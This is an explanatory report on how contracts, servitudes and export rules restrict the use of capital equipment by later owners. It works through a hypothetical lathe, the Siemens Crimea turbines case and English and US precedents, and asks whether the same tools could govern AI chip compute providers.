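# Use restrictions that follow industrial equipment to later owners and users, and whether they could govern AI compute providers

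## Capital equipment, its later owners and the ways to restrict its use

Capital equipment is durable, costly machinery that a business uses to produce goods or services, such as a lathe, a turbine or an AI server. Makers usually sell it outright, and the buyer can then use it, rent it out or resell it. Some sales come with a use restriction, a term that limits what the equipment may be used for, who may use it or where. Governments also impose such terms, mostly on exports. But a machine may have four owners in thirty years, and perhaps only the first agreed to a restriction.

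The same problem now arises with AI chips, whose users often do not own them. Nvidia, the largest supplier, reportedly set conditions in 2026 for companies that rent out its chips, and a US rule on remote access to chips took effect that November.

### Why control a machine after selling it?

Sellers restrict use largely for financial reasons. They often want to charge different customers different prices for the same thing (price discrimination), which fails if customers who pay little can resell to those who would have paid a lot. The publisher John Wiley sold textbooks more cheaply in Asia than in the United States, and a student, Supap Kirtsaeng, imported the Asian copies and resold them for profit. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that copyright law gave Wiley no way to stop him. A lathe maker that sells to training colleges at half price faces the same risk, and a "teaching only"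 clause is the obvious way to reduce it.

Makers also have service income to protect. Machines need parts, calibration and repairs for years, so a maker can sell a machine at a thin margin and earn its money on upkeep. This works only as long as owners keep coming back, which gives the maker a motive to control who may repair the machine and whether a second owner gets any support.

Safety is the more respectable reason to restrict how later owners use equipment. In *The New Servitudes*, Van Houweling (2008) asked whether a manufacturer can attach a restriction to medical equipment that specifies how anyone who acquires it may use it. A maker of single-use devices would want such a restriction because a hospital that cleans and reuses a device may harm a patient, who might then sue the maker.

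Keeping equipment from enemies is mainly a government aim. *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, attributes US controls on AI chips to concern about military and malign uses. The firm warns that the controls apply to the hardware "in perpetuity", so even operators outside the United States may face liability.

Enforcement depends partly on whether the maker gains from it. A maker whose prices or service income are at stake will watch its customers and sue them. A maker that has promised to keep its lathes out of weapons plants pays for the checks but gains little when they succeed, beyond keeping its good name and getting its next export licence. Any attempt to protect the public through a private seller's terms therefore relies on a seller with little to gain from enforcing them.

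### A lathe with a clause

A maker sells a precision lathe to A. The contract contains an end-use clause, in which a buyer promises to use equipment only for stated purposes or not to use it for forbidden ones. This clause forbids weapons work. A few years later, A resells the lathe to B, who takes an order for missile parts. C, a technician, services the machine twice a year. Which of A, B and C does the clause bind?

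The contract binds A, who made it with the maker, so the two are "in privity". Under the rule of privity, a contract generally binds only those who are party to it. According to an Oxford University Press summary for law students, the rule means that an outsider cannot sue for a benefit under the contract, and the parties cannot impose a burden on an outsider.

B is a downstream buyer, meaning anyone who acquires the equipment after the first buyer. B has dealt only with A, so B breaks no promise by making missile parts. Whether A has broken one depends on the contract's wording. If A promised only that A would do no weapons work, A kept the promise up to the day of the sale, and the sale did not breach it. If A also accepted a flow-down clause, which obliges a buyer to put the same restriction into its own contracts with later buyers or users, then selling without it was a breach and the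 maker can sue A. But A no longer has the lathe and may no longer be in business.

*Contract-Wrapped Property* (D'Onfro, 2024) describes a similar case, in which Owners sell heirloom rosebushes to Florist, who agrees not to sell the roses in the Owners' home state. Florist then sells some to Wedding Planner, who lives in that state and knows about the agreement. Contract law lets the Owners sue Florist but not Wedding Planner. Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs outside contract, may help if they can show that Wedding Planner knew of the contract and intentionally procured its breach, and that the breach harmed them. Even then, a court would probably award money, but the Owners want the sales to stop. Florist's sale itself broke the agreement, whereas A's sale to B does not break a clause that says only "no weapons work". The lathe maker is therefore in a weaker position than the Owners,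 because there may be no breach for B to have procured.

C does not own the lathe and made no promise about its use. The clause does not stop C from keeping it accurate enough for missile work. But C sees what is being made on the lathe, which the maker never does. If C works for the maker or depends on it for parts, the maker can at least ask C how the lathe is being used.

The maker might try to attach the restriction to the lathe itself, so that it bound B whatever B had signed. Landowners routinely attach restrictions to land. In D'Onfro's example, the owners of a plot keep the northern half and sell the southern half on condition that its owner never permits hunting there. If the parties document and record the condition properly, the next owner of the southern half must respect it too. But a lathe is a chattel, meaning movable property rather than land. ICLR's *Chattel*, a glossary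 entry from an English publisher of law reports, defines anything fixed to land as a fixture rather than a chattel, so people can dispute which category a heavy machine bolted to a factory floor belongs to.

Courts have mostly refused to let restrictions on chattels (movable goods) follow the goods to later buyers, even when those buyers had notice, meaning that they knew of the restriction or the law treats them as having known. In *John D. Park & Sons v. Hartman*, a 1907 US appeals case that D'Onfro discusses, a discount reseller of medicines knew that the manufacturer had imposed price controls and other terms on the druggist who supplied it. The court still ruled against the manufacturer, holding that such a contract "cannot be annexed to a chattel so as to follow the article".

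Notice still matters, because the tort claim against Wedding Planner depends on it and because one of the main reasons courts are suspicious of these restrictions is the fear of burdening buyers who could not easily have found out about them. Land has public records that a buyer can search, but a second-hand lathe normally has none. In *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, Klerman and Bechtold propose filling this gap with existing registries and new technologies, and charging registration and renewal fees to discourage people from maintaining trivial or obsolete restrictions.

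### Three questions and six methods

The lathe example suggests judging any method of control by whether the restriction binds a given owner or user, whether anyone can detect a breach, and whether a breach carries a serious penalty.

The maker's clause binds A but is hard to enforce. No one outside the workshop can tell whether the lathe is cutting a pump shaft or a missile part, and A's order book is private. The remedy is also weak, because damages for breach of contract normally compensate the claimant's loss, and the maker loses nothing if A machines gun barrels. The Oxford University Press summary describes a similar problem when a promise benefits an outsider. The person with the right to sue has suffered no financial loss and so cannot obtain a substantial remedy. A promise not to do weapons work raises the same problem because the people it protects are not parties to the contract.

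Makers and governments have six main ways to try to restrict how later owners use equipment. A contract binds the buyer who signs it, and the maker relies on that buyer to pass the restriction on. A servitude is a restriction attached to the property itself, so it binds later owners who never agreed to it. Under a lease, the maker keeps ownership, so the customer has no title to resell and must eventually return the machine. A patent or software licence lets the maker treat forbidden use as infringement, even by a later owner who promised nothing, although an authorised sale generally ends that power over the item sold. Service dependence lets the maker withhold the parts, updates, diagnostics or technicians that an owner needs to keep a machine working. A government condition is backed by public law, with fines and sometimes prison, and can bind people who never dealt with the maker.

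In practice, these methods mix. Greenberg Traurig advises data-centre operators to have customers certify that they will not use the service to develop AI for military or surveillance purposes, and to reserve the rights to audit and terminate. These contract terms serve a government purpose. Technical controls can also replace legal ones. *Personal Property Servitudes* (Robinson 2004) argued that the traditional hostility to restrictions on later owners was misguided, and that legal limits on them might prove ineffectual anyway once sellers could build the restrictions into the product. For example, a maker whose lathe needs a fresh code to start has less need to go to court.

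### From chipmaking tool to tenant

An AI server is a computer built around accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Making these chips requires other capital equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and it supplies lithography machines to all manufacturers of AI accelerators, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA as leading suppliers of tools for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection. This equipment goes to chip factories, above all those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, whose leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators relied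 on its technology.

Chip factories usually make chips that other companies design. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia has more than 80% of the market for the graphics processors (GPUs) that most AI work runs on. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies to manufacture, assemble, package and test its products, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). AMD is its closest rival, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design their own chips. Server makers then combine these chips with memory, ordinary processors and network parts into machines ready for a data centre.

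A compute provider is a company that owns or operates AI chips in data centres and rents out their use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest. A neocloud is a compute provider whose main business is renting out AI chips. The biggest neocloud, CoreWeave, ran 43 data centres at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Compute providers' customers, called tenants, rent computing capacity without owning the chips. Tenants can be large companies. The research group Epoch AI found in early 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic owned only a small share of the computing power they used, though Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips that year.

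Bargaining power varies a good deal along this chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced chip packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174, while cloud computing scores only 1,410, the equivalent of about seven equal firms. On the OECD's figure, Nvidia's share alone would put AI graphics processors at 6,400 or more. A tenant who dislikes one provider's terms can therefore try another more easily than a provider can replace Nvidia.

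Concentration does not by itself prove market power, as Akimitsu grants, but the index is a better indicator of it where buyers have no alternative to a step in the supply chain. Akimitsu also finds that an upstream chokepoint threatens buyers with losing the input rather than paying more for it, because the input is a small share of the final cost. That fits gallium better than accelerators, which are a large part of a data centre's cost. Still, a provider that has promised capacity to its tenants would fear a missed delivery more than most lawsuits.

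An AI server fits the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) definition of capital assets, which are productive tools that a business can re-use in future periods after buying them. A compute provider uses the same server day after day to produce a service that it sells, and CoreWeave's committed customer contracts had an average length of about five years at the end of 2025. US national accounts count business purchases of computers as private fixed investment, and Epoch AI uses that series, available as FRED's *Private fixed investment* (2026), to estimate spending on AI data centres. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $193.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reports an analyst's warning that the decline in other equipment spending was broad.

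AI servers differ from lathes in two ways. Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every year instead of every two to four years, as the OECD notes, and this gives first owners a reason to sell early. The more important difference is that servers can be used remotely. Anyone who wants to use B's lathe has to go to the workshop or send someone, but a tenant can run a server from another continent without ever possessing anything that a customs officer could stop.

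A compute provider is sometimes in A's position in the lathe story. Nvidia's *Segment Information* includes cloud providers and AI model makers among the company's direct customers, along with distributors, server makers and system integrators. But Epoch AI points out that Nvidia often sells to its final customers through server manufacturers or other distributors. In a sale through a server maker, the server maker is A and the compute provider is B. A company that only houses other people's servers is closer to C. A compute provider's tenant resembles a customer who hires B's lathe by the hour. The tenant may also have customers of its own, as Microsoft does when it rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again.

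Ownership can also change without an ordinary sale. CoreWeave finances its infrastructure mainly with debt tied to particular assets, and Epoch AI notes that a cluster of AI chips may serve as collateral for a loan. If a lender seized the servers after a default and sold them, they would pass to another owner, whom the parties to the first contract may not have anticipated.

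## End-use clauses in contracts of sale

A maker can add an end-use clause to a sale contract at almost no cost, so most attempts to control equipment after sale start there. The clause in the lathe example, a bare promise by A to do no weapons work, is about the weakest kind. Terms on resale, inspection and money give the maker much stronger claims against A, but the maker needs something more to enforce the restriction against B.

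### The parts of a working clause

Small differences in wording can change how long the central promise about use lasts. Customers of Instron, which makes materials-testing machines, agree in its *Export Control* terms that the goods "will not be used for purposes associated with any chemical, biological, nuclear weapons". That promise lasts as long as the customer has the machine. In a set of sale terms headed *Trade regulations*, the purchaser guarantees that the products "are not intended for use" in weapons or for any other military purpose. A buyer who had no such intention at the time of sale but later accepts a missile order has arguably kept that guarantee.

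A promise about use doesn't stop A from selling the lathe, so the maker also needs a ban on resale without its consent. One equipment contract in Law Insider's collection *Common use of EXPORT LICENSING Clause in Contracts* requires prior approval before the buyer resells, diverts or re-exports equipment outside the approved country. Under that wording, A could still sell the lathe to B within that country. To control that sale, the maker needs the ban to cover every resale, and it can then withhold consent until B signs an agreement.

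A weak flow-down clause only requires the buyer to copy the restriction into its contract with its own customer, so the buyer has met its obligation once the customer signs. A strong one makes the buyer responsible for what the customer does. In Law Insider's *Common use of Export Sales Clause in Contracts*, the purchaser "shall cause the end user to comply" with US export law. If the end user breaks that law, the purchaser is in breach even if its paperwork was careful. Governments sometimes require sellers to pass on particular restrictions, as the EU does with its "no re-export to Russia" clause.

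The maker also needs a way to find out how the equipment is being used. Under *Trade regulations*, the buyer must on request tell the seller who the end customer is, where the goods are going and what they are for, but this gives the seller only a written answer. An audit right lets the maker send someone to inspect the equipment, but A can grant access only to its own premises. Once the lathe has been resold and is in B's workshop, the maker needs B's permission to enter.

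Many sellers reserve a right to stop supplying. Under Siemens' *Extended Reservation Clause*, the German engineering company need not perform a contract if it judges that sanctions or embargoes put it at risk. This right gives a seller some power while the buyer is waiting for a delivery, but very little after the last one arrives. The remaining part of a strong clause is agreed damages, a sum fixed in advance that A must pay for a breach.

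### Why the clause stops at A, and how a maker might reach B

Because of privity, A's promises do not pass to B with title to the lathe. The maker also cannot sue B as owner, since it gave up ownership when it sold the lathe to A. Its claim against B must therefore rest on a promise B made or a wrong B committed.

The simplest solution is for B to make a promise directly to the maker. If A needs the maker's consent to resell, the maker can demand that promise before agreeing. In English or American law the maker must normally give B something in return, such as letting B take over the warranty or agreeing to service the machine. But if A ignores the consent clause, the maker has no chance to demand a promise from B, and those are the sales that worry the maker most.

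With an ordinary flow-down clause, B makes its promise to A. If B machines missile parts, A can sue B but has no reason to. Each resale is also another chance for a seller to leave out the clause. If every seller remembers to include it four times out of five, it reaches a machine's fourth owner, after three resales, only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

Assignment transfers a contract's benefits but not its duties. A can assign B its right to warranty repairs, but B does not thereby take on A's duty to avoid weapons work. Novation does transfer the duty. The maker, A and B must all agree to replace the old contract with a new one in which B takes A's place, and the maker usually releases A. Makers often reserve control over transfers. Under the sale terms of Moog, which makes motion-control equipment, the contract is "personal to Buyer", who may not assign or delegate any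 part of it without written consent. Such a term stops A from assigning the warranty to B without that consent, but it does not put B under any obligation.

Third-party rights can let the maker enforce a flow-down clause against a later buyer. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly gives that right, and in some cases if the term is meant to benefit the outsider. American courts protect "intended beneficiaries" in a similar way. A's contract with B can therefore include a sentence that lets the maker enforce the no-weapons promise directly against B. But standard forms often exclude third-party rights. Moog's terms, with one exception, exclude enforcement "by any person not a party". If A resells on such a form without changing it, the maker has no claim under it.

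If B has promised nothing to anyone, the maker can still try suing B for inducing breach of contract, the tort that might have helped the rosebush owners. The lathe example had no breach, but if A's contract bans resale without the maker's consent, A breaks the contract by selling to B without it. *British Motor Trade Association v Salvadori* (1949) is a close English precedent. New cars were scarce after the war, and buyers had to promise not to resell them within a set period without the association's consent. Traders who knew about these promises bought the cars anyway to resell at a profit. The court held the traders liable even though the owners had been glad to sell.

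The tort is of little use against a buyer who learns of the ban after the sale, because the breach is already complete. But if A accepted the strong kind of flow-down clause, B's own misuse puts A in breach again. A maker that finds B and tells it about the clause could argue that B is now knowingly causing that new breach. The argument is plausible but much less secure than B's signed agreement to the clause.

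### What a court would award

Whether a maker can prove loss depends on why it wanted the restriction. If it sells a $200,000 lathe to a training college for $100,000 on a "teaching only" term, and the college takes on commercial work, the maker can point to the $100,000 discount. If A pays full price and then makes missile parts, the maker has no such figure. It may lose reputation, orders or a future export licence, but those losses are uncertain and come later, and A will argue that something else caused them.

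Some makers also ask for an indemnity. Henkel's *Equipment Sales Terms and Conditions* (2026) require the purchaser to cover losses connected with its installation or use of the equipment. This helps if an injured worker sues Henkel, but not if the purchaser's use of the equipment never results in costs for the maker.

Agreed damages suit the weapons case better, because the maker need not prove what it lost. Courts will not enforce the sum if it is a penalty. English judges ask whether it is out of all proportion to the maker's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, which can go beyond recovering financial loss. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a motorist who had overstayed in a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in almost every US state, difficulty in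 proving the loss counts in favour of enforcing a reasonable sum. A charge equal to the price of the lathe might well survive in either country, while one of a hundred times the price would look like a penalty. Even if the charge is enforceable, the maker can collect it only from A, and only if A can pay.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and anyone who disobeys one risks fines or prison. Courts grant injunctions fairly readily to hold a party to a promise *not* to do something. If the maker learns that A is about to sell the lathe, an injunction can prevent the sale. After the sale, an injunction against A achieves nothing, and the maker can obtain one against B only through one of the claims described above.

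### The Siemens turbines in Crimea

Siemens had nearly every protection a careful lawyer would recommend, but its turbines still ended up in Crimea, where it had forbidden them to go. Crimea was drawing about 80% of its electricity from mainland Ukraine when Russia annexed it in 2014, according to *How Siemens chose to ignore the obvious*, a detailed investigation by Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet hostile to the company. Russia planned two gas power stations there, in Sevastopol and Simferopol, using turbines larger than any that Russian industry could build. EU sanctions barred European firms from supplying energy equipment to Crimea, but not to Russia itself.

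In March 2015 a joint venture, 65% owned by Siemens and 35% by the Russian company Power Machines, signed a contract worth nearly €213 million with Technopromexport, a subsidiary of the Russian state corporation Rostec. The venture delivered four turbines, officially for a new power station at Taman in southern Russia, across the strait from Crimea. The contract named Taman and prohibited use in Crimea, and Technopromexport guaranteed that the turbines would not serve power stations connected to the Crimean grid. Fox Business' *Germany's Siemens says Russia sent turbines to Crimea* reported that, according to Siemens, the customer had also confirmed several times in writing that the turbines would not go to Crimea. In 2016 the head of Siemens in Russia told an interviewer that the company felt comfortable because the contract contained so many export-control conditions, and that the turbines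 were so big that their location could be seen from space.

By then the turbines already had a new owner. On 16 October 2015, seven months after the original sale, Technopromexport had agreed to resell all four to a sister company with almost the same name and the same registered address, also controlled by Rostec. Siemens later told the court that the resale contract left out the restrictions in the original, according to Euromaidan Press' *Siemens fails to convince Russian court that it was duped*. Technopromexport, which was in A's position in the lathe example, entered insolvency proceedings in early 2016 and was bankrupt by April 2017.

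Siemens had warnings that the Taman project was a cover story. The Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reported this in June 2015, and Siemens answered that it had no reason to believe it. The government planned a 660-megawatt station at Taman, later cut to 450, but the four turbines suited plants totalling 940 megawatts, exactly the size of the Crimean project. Siemens told the German broadcaster DW that it saw the first reliable signs of a planned breach only in September 2016, and that it stopped all deliveries when it saw that the Taman plant was on hold (Bushuev, 2017, *Siemens sees itself as a victim in the Crimean affair*). Technopromexport complained to the police that it had paid for parts that Siemens was withholding. According to a source quoted by the newspaper *Kommersant*, Siemens staff visited the turbines at their storage site in autumn 2016, so the company had something like an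 audit.

UNIAN's *Russia's TPE says Siemens declined to buy back turbines* reported Technopromexport's claim that it had offered the turbines back in 2016 and that Siemens refused. In its July 2017 statement, however, Siemens said it was renewing an earlier offer to buy them back. By then, photographs of the turbines in Sevastopol had appeared, and Siemens confirmed that all four had been modified and moved to Crimea.

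Siemens faced a privity problem when it sued in Moscow in July 2017, because its joint venture had signed the contract and Siemens had not. It therefore named the joint venture as a party on the advice of its Russian lawyers, a company spokesman said in a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. The joint venture filed a separate suit that September.

Siemens sued mainly to get the turbines back. It asked the court to void both the original sale and the resale, arguing that Technopromexport had lied about Taman, and offered to return €150 million, according to UNIAN's *Moscow court rejects Siemens claim on return of "Crimea turbines"*. This was a sensible choice, because Siemens had already been paid and damages would have left the turbines in Crimea. Siemens also asked the court to impound the turbines while the case ran, but the court refused. Siemens had argued that removing them after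 installation might be impossible, and that use would turn them into second-hand goods at a loss to the company, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Court once more rejects Siemens request to impound turbines supplied to Crimea*.

Technopromexport's lawyers replied that two Russian companies had made the contract under Russian law, and that Siemens wanted Russian courts to enforce EU sanctions on Russian soil, TASS reported from the hearing. Kyiv Post's *Moscow arbitration court rejects Siemens motion* reports that, in the joint venture's suit, they also argued that the venture could not show how anyone had violated its rights and was really pressing claims on behalf of the EU. This defence relies on the difficulty a maker has in suing when it has suffered no loss of its own.

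The Moscow court dismissed Siemens's claim on 14 December 2017, finding no proof that Technopromexport had deceived the sellers about the deal. It also refused Technopromexport's request, made in a countersuit, to strike out the clauses banning supply to Crimea, according to Meduza's *A Moscow court says Russia doesn’t have to give back the four* (2017). The clauses therefore remained valid but did not get the turbines back for Siemens. The joint venture lost its own case on 10 January 2018, according to UNIAN's *Moscow Arbitration Court turns down Siemens claim over Crimean turbines*. Appeals failed that spring, and in October Russia's Supreme Court declined to hear the case, TASS's *Russian Supreme Court turns down Siemens’ appeal against court rulings* reported.

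A Moscow judge was unlikely to order a state company to dismantle a power project that the Russian government badly wanted, so the judgments are poor evidence of how such a clause would fare in London or New York. The events before the trial are more informative, because a resale to an affiliate and an insolvency would make the clause harder to enforce in any court. If the contract restricted resale, the seller would at least have had a promising claim in England against the sister company for inducing breach, because that company could hardly have denied knowing about the restriction.

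Siemens also refused any deliveries or services for installation, commissioning or warranty, according to UNIAN's *Firm part-owned by Siemens hired to help install turbines in Crimea*, but both power stations were running at full capacity by March 2019. Public penalties for the breach came faster than private ones. In August 2017 the EU sanctioned both Technopromexport companies and officials involved, and Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2017/1418* (2017) lists the breach of the original sale contract among its reasons. In March 2025 a Hamburg court sent two former Siemens executives to trial on charges of helping the turbines reach Crimea, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Two ex-Siemens execs to be tried in Germany over Russia sanctions violations* (2025). Four days after losing in Moscow, Siemens promised to keep full control over delivery and installation for its next big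 Russian contract.

### Terms printed on the product

Some sellers print terms on the product itself instead of relying on a chain of contracts, hoping that anyone who keeps the product will count as having agreed. Tamko, an American roofing manufacturer, printed its terms on the wrapping of its shingles, including a clause that sends disputes to arbitration instead of court. It meant the terms to cover the building's owner and even people who buy the building within a few years. Most of these people never see the wrapping, because roofers tear it off and throw it away.

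Courts have split over whether this works. Florida homeowners sued Tamko over their shingles, and the federal appeals court for the region sent them to arbitration (Justia, *Dye v. Tamko Building Products, Inc*, 2018). The judges reasoned that by authorising their roofers to buy shingles, the homeowners had also authorised them to accept the terms of purchase. They wrote that "modern consumers are on notice that products come with warranties" (quoted in Florida Construction Legal Updates, *Owners Bound by Arbitration Clause on Roofing Shingles Packaging*). A federal judge in Kansas likewise enforced an arbitration clause on shingle packaging against an Illinois condominium, according to Mealey's *Arbitration Clause Added To Roof Shingles Deemed Enforceable In Class Suit* (2022).

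Oklahoma's Supreme Court, by contrast, refused to enforce an arbitration clause printed on Tamko's shingle wrappers. Contractors had put the shingles on a couple's house in 2007. The shingles were failing by 2016, and Tamko offered limited replacement and a $100 credit towards installation (Midpage, *Williams v. TAMKO Building Products*, 2019). The court held that the couple could not have known of the clause and that their contractors had no authority to accept it for them (Carlton Fields, *Oklahoma Supreme Court Reverses Course*). A Missouri appeals court had also refused to enforce the wrapper terms. TAMKO Building Products (2016) asked the US Supreme Court to intervene in the Missouri case, arguing that failing to read a contract has never released anyone from it.

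Even the Florida decision would not help the lathe maker much. The homeowners lost because the roofers were buying for them. A bought the lathe for itself, used it for years and then sold it, so A had no authority to accept anything on B's behalf. The homeowners had also sued Tamko, which used the clause only to send the dispute to arbitration, and a federal statute protects arbitration agreements. A maker trying to stop B from machining missile parts would have to bring the suit itself, and no such statute would support it.

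## Restrictions attached to the equipment itself

A lathe maker whose end-use clause binds only the first buyer would prefer a restriction that stays with the lathe, whoever owns it. Landowners have been able to impose something like this since 1848, but lawyers still disagree about whether sellers of goods should be able to do the same.

### From a London garden to ships and tobacco

In 1808 Tulk, who owned houses in Leicester Square, sold the garden in the middle to a buyer who promised to keep it open and free of buildings. The garden changed hands several times before Moxhay bought it. His deed did not contain the promise, but he admitted he had known about it. When Moxhay planned to build there, Tulk went to the Court of Chancery.

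In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848) the court ordered Moxhay not to build. Lord Cottenham reasoned that land sold with a restriction fetches less, so it would be unfair if the buyer could resell it the next day at full price to someone free to ignore the restriction. Lawyers call this kind of restriction an equitable servitude because Chancery applied equity, a body of rules its judges had developed to supplement the common law. Judges later limited the rule to promises *not* to do something, and in England to promises that benefit other land, as the open garden benefited Tulk's houses.

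The price argument applies equally to the training college's half-price lathe. But the maker owns no neighbouring land that benefits when B turns down missile work.

Ten years after *Tulk*, an English court seemed ready to extend the rule to goods. In *De Mattos v Gibson* (1858), a shipowner had chartered (hired out) his ship to De Mattos and then mortgaged it to Gibson, who knew about the charter. The court granted an injunction to stop Gibson from interfering. Lord Justice Knight Bruce stated the general principle that someone who acquires land or goods, knowing of an earlier contract about their use, must not use them in a way that conflicts with that contract and materially harms the other party. MacCormack (1960), in *Privity of Contract*, traces a century of confusion to the question of whether this principle was ever law.

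Two 1904 cases, however, refused to enforce a seller's terms against later buyers. In *Taddy v Sterious*, a tobacco manufacturer printed a minimum retail price on its packets, with a notice that anyone who accepted the goods accepted the terms. Sterious bought the tobacco from a wholesaler, knew of the terms and undercut the price. The court held that the manufacturer could not stop him. *McGruther v Pitcher* rejected a similar price condition. In 1919 Lord Justice Scrutton drew a much broader rule from these cases, that knowing about a seller's terms does not bind a later buyer of goods who was not a party to the contract. MacCormack objects that neither case supports so broad a rule, because both concerned the price of goods and Knight Bruce had been talking about their use.

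*Lord Strathcona v Dominion Coal* (1926) again concerned a ship, a steamship that Dominion Coal had chartered in 1914 for ten years. After a series of sales, the ship passed in 1920 to a new owner that knew of the charter and had accepted an obligation to respect it, but then refused to do so. The Privy Council, then the highest court for much of the British Empire, adopted Knight Bruce's principle and upheld an injunction against any use of the ship that conflicted with the charter.

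The judges then had to explain why Taddy, the tobacco manufacturer, had lost. They pointed to the new shipowner's express acceptance of the charter and required the claimant to have a continuing interest in the ship. MacCormack finds the interest requirement hard to apply. Dominion Coal's interest in the ship came from its contract, as did any interest Taddy had in its tobacco.

*Port Line v Ben Line* (1958) is the most thorough English judgment on whether restrictions on equipment bind later owners, and the one most opposed to enforcing them. Silver Line chartered a ship to Port Line until about September 1957 and sold it to Ben Line partway through the charter. Ben Line immediately chartered the ship back to Silver Line so that Port Line could go on using it. The British government then requisitioned the ship for about three months during the Suez crisis and paid Ben Line compensation,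 and Port Line claimed that money. Ben Line had known that a charter existed but had never read it.

Mr Justice Diplock held that Port Line had no claim against Ben Line and that the Privy Council had decided *Strathcona* wrongly. He added that, even if *Strathcona* was right, it applied only when the later buyer actually knew of the charterer's rights at the time it bought the ship. The charterer could then stop uses that conflicted with those rights, but could not make the new owner carry its cargo. MacCormack thinks that Diplock disliked the principle and presented his dislike as a matter of logic. Diplock did not need to reject the principle to decide the case, because Port Line wanted money and was not trying to stop any use of the ship.

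Another English judge accepted Knight Bruce's principle in *Swiss Bank v Lloyds Bank* (1979), but as an equitable version of the tort of inducing breach of contract, so it gives the maker little beyond the tort claim it could already try. The maker is also in a weaker position than De Mattos and Dominion Coal, who had hired the ships and needed them for their own cargo. A maker that has sold its lathe outright and been paid has no use of its own to protect and is only objecting to how someone else uses the machine.

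### The American exceptions

US courts start from the rule in *Park v. Hartman*, the medicines case, that a seller cannot attach a restriction to goods. D'Onfro finds very few decisions that openly depart from it. Lawyers usually cite three of them, all from the 1950s.

The earliest of these cases concerned a jukebox that Pratte installed in a luncheonette under a contract of fourteen and a half years. The contract gave the owner, Larochelle, 40% of the takings and barred all other coin-operated machines. About a year later Larochelle sold the business to Balatsos. The sale documents did not mention the jukebox, but Balatsos knew it was there under some contract and counted its income when he valued the business. When he learned that his share was only 40%, he told Pratte to remove it. In *Pratte v. Balatsos*, Duncan (1955) wrote for New Hampshire's highest court that Pratte had a right resembling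 an equitable servitude, enforceable against a buyer with notice. The court relied partly on old English cases about pubs that had to buy their beer from one brewer.

But Pratte never sold the jukebox. The burden fell on the luncheonette, whose new owner had to keep Pratte's machine, so the case is only a loose precedent for a restriction on a machine that the claimant has sold. Zechariah Chafee, the Harvard law professor whose 1928 article had started the modern debate, complained that the court had never asked whether such restrictions were a good idea. When the case returned, Blandin (1957) answered for the majority that Chafee had criticised the reasoning and not the result. Chief Justice Kenison, who had dissented the first time, now concurred only because the earlier ruling had become state law, and referred to its "baleful implications".

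Lillie's opinion in *Nadell & Co. v. Grasso* (1959) describes a California dispute over jars of Kraft fruit salad. The shipment froze on a Southern Pacific train, and the lids rose off the jars. The railway sold it to Nadell, a dealer in damaged goods, on condition that it never reached shops under the Kraft name. Nadell resold it to Vizcarra, whose invoice required him to empty the jars and return them with the lids. Ross, a manager at Nadell, had suggested Vizcarra as a buyer and helped word the invoice. Ross then left Nadell, bought 270 cases from Vizcarra in the original jars and began selling them.

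The appeals court upheld an injunction against Ross, although he had promised Nadell nothing as a buyer. Nadell stood to lose the railway's business, and the court treated that goodwill as property worth protecting. It limited the ruling to "the peculiar, and perhaps unique, facts", and a buyer could hardly have had better notice than Ross, who had helped write the restriction. D'Onfro reports that a California appeals court has since read *Nadell* as allowing servitudes on goods in some situations.

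*Nadell* cites an older case about industrial machinery. In 1891 a printer of railway tickets, the New York Bank Note Company, ordered a press from the manufacturer Kidder for $4,500. It paid Kidder another $1,500 to keep presses that could print strip tickets out of its competitors' hands for up to twenty years. But Kidder supplied a competitor, Hamilton, which knew of the deal by the time it bought its second press. A New York court held that a buyer with notice had to respect such a restriction. That ruling would have been the closest thing to a precedent for the lathe maker, but the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed the judgment in *New York Bank Note Co. v. Hamilton Bank Note Engraving & Printing Co* (1905).

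The strongest surviving equipment case concerns a ship, the *Abaco Queen*. West India, which ran car ferries between the United States and Cuba, sold her in 1956 for $750,000 to National Container, which wanted to carry wood pulp from the Bahamas. The contract banned ferry service between five southern states and Cuba for ten years. A flow-down clause required every later buyer to sign the same restriction, and National Container would owe $1.25 million if any later owner broke it, "whether or not such purchasers have agreed". These terms are stronger than any in the lathe contract.

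National Container soon resold the ship, with the restriction, to Tropical Marine for $875,000. Tri-Continental, a finance company, lent $775,000 of that against a mortgage on the ship. It knew about the restriction, but the mortgage did not mention it. When Tropical Marine defaulted, Tri-Continental asked the court to sell the ship free of the restriction. Tri-Continental lost on appeal (Hutcheson, 1959, *Tri-continental Financial Corporation v. Tropical Marine Enterprises, Inc*).

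The trial judge, Simpson (1958), had held that the ban was an equitable servitude and bound any buyer who had notice of it. The appeals court reached the same result but deliberately did not decide whether the restriction ran with the ship. Hutcheson reasoned that a lender that had financed the purchase with full knowledge of the restriction could not fairly destroy it and leave others to pay for the breach. Judge Tuttle dissented. He thought fairness favored National Container's successor no more than Tri-Continental, because the successor had taken the lender's money at the closing without asking for the restriction to go into the mortgage. On Hutcheson's reasoning, a stranger who bought the ship years later, knowing of the ban but having had no part in the original deal, might still escape it.

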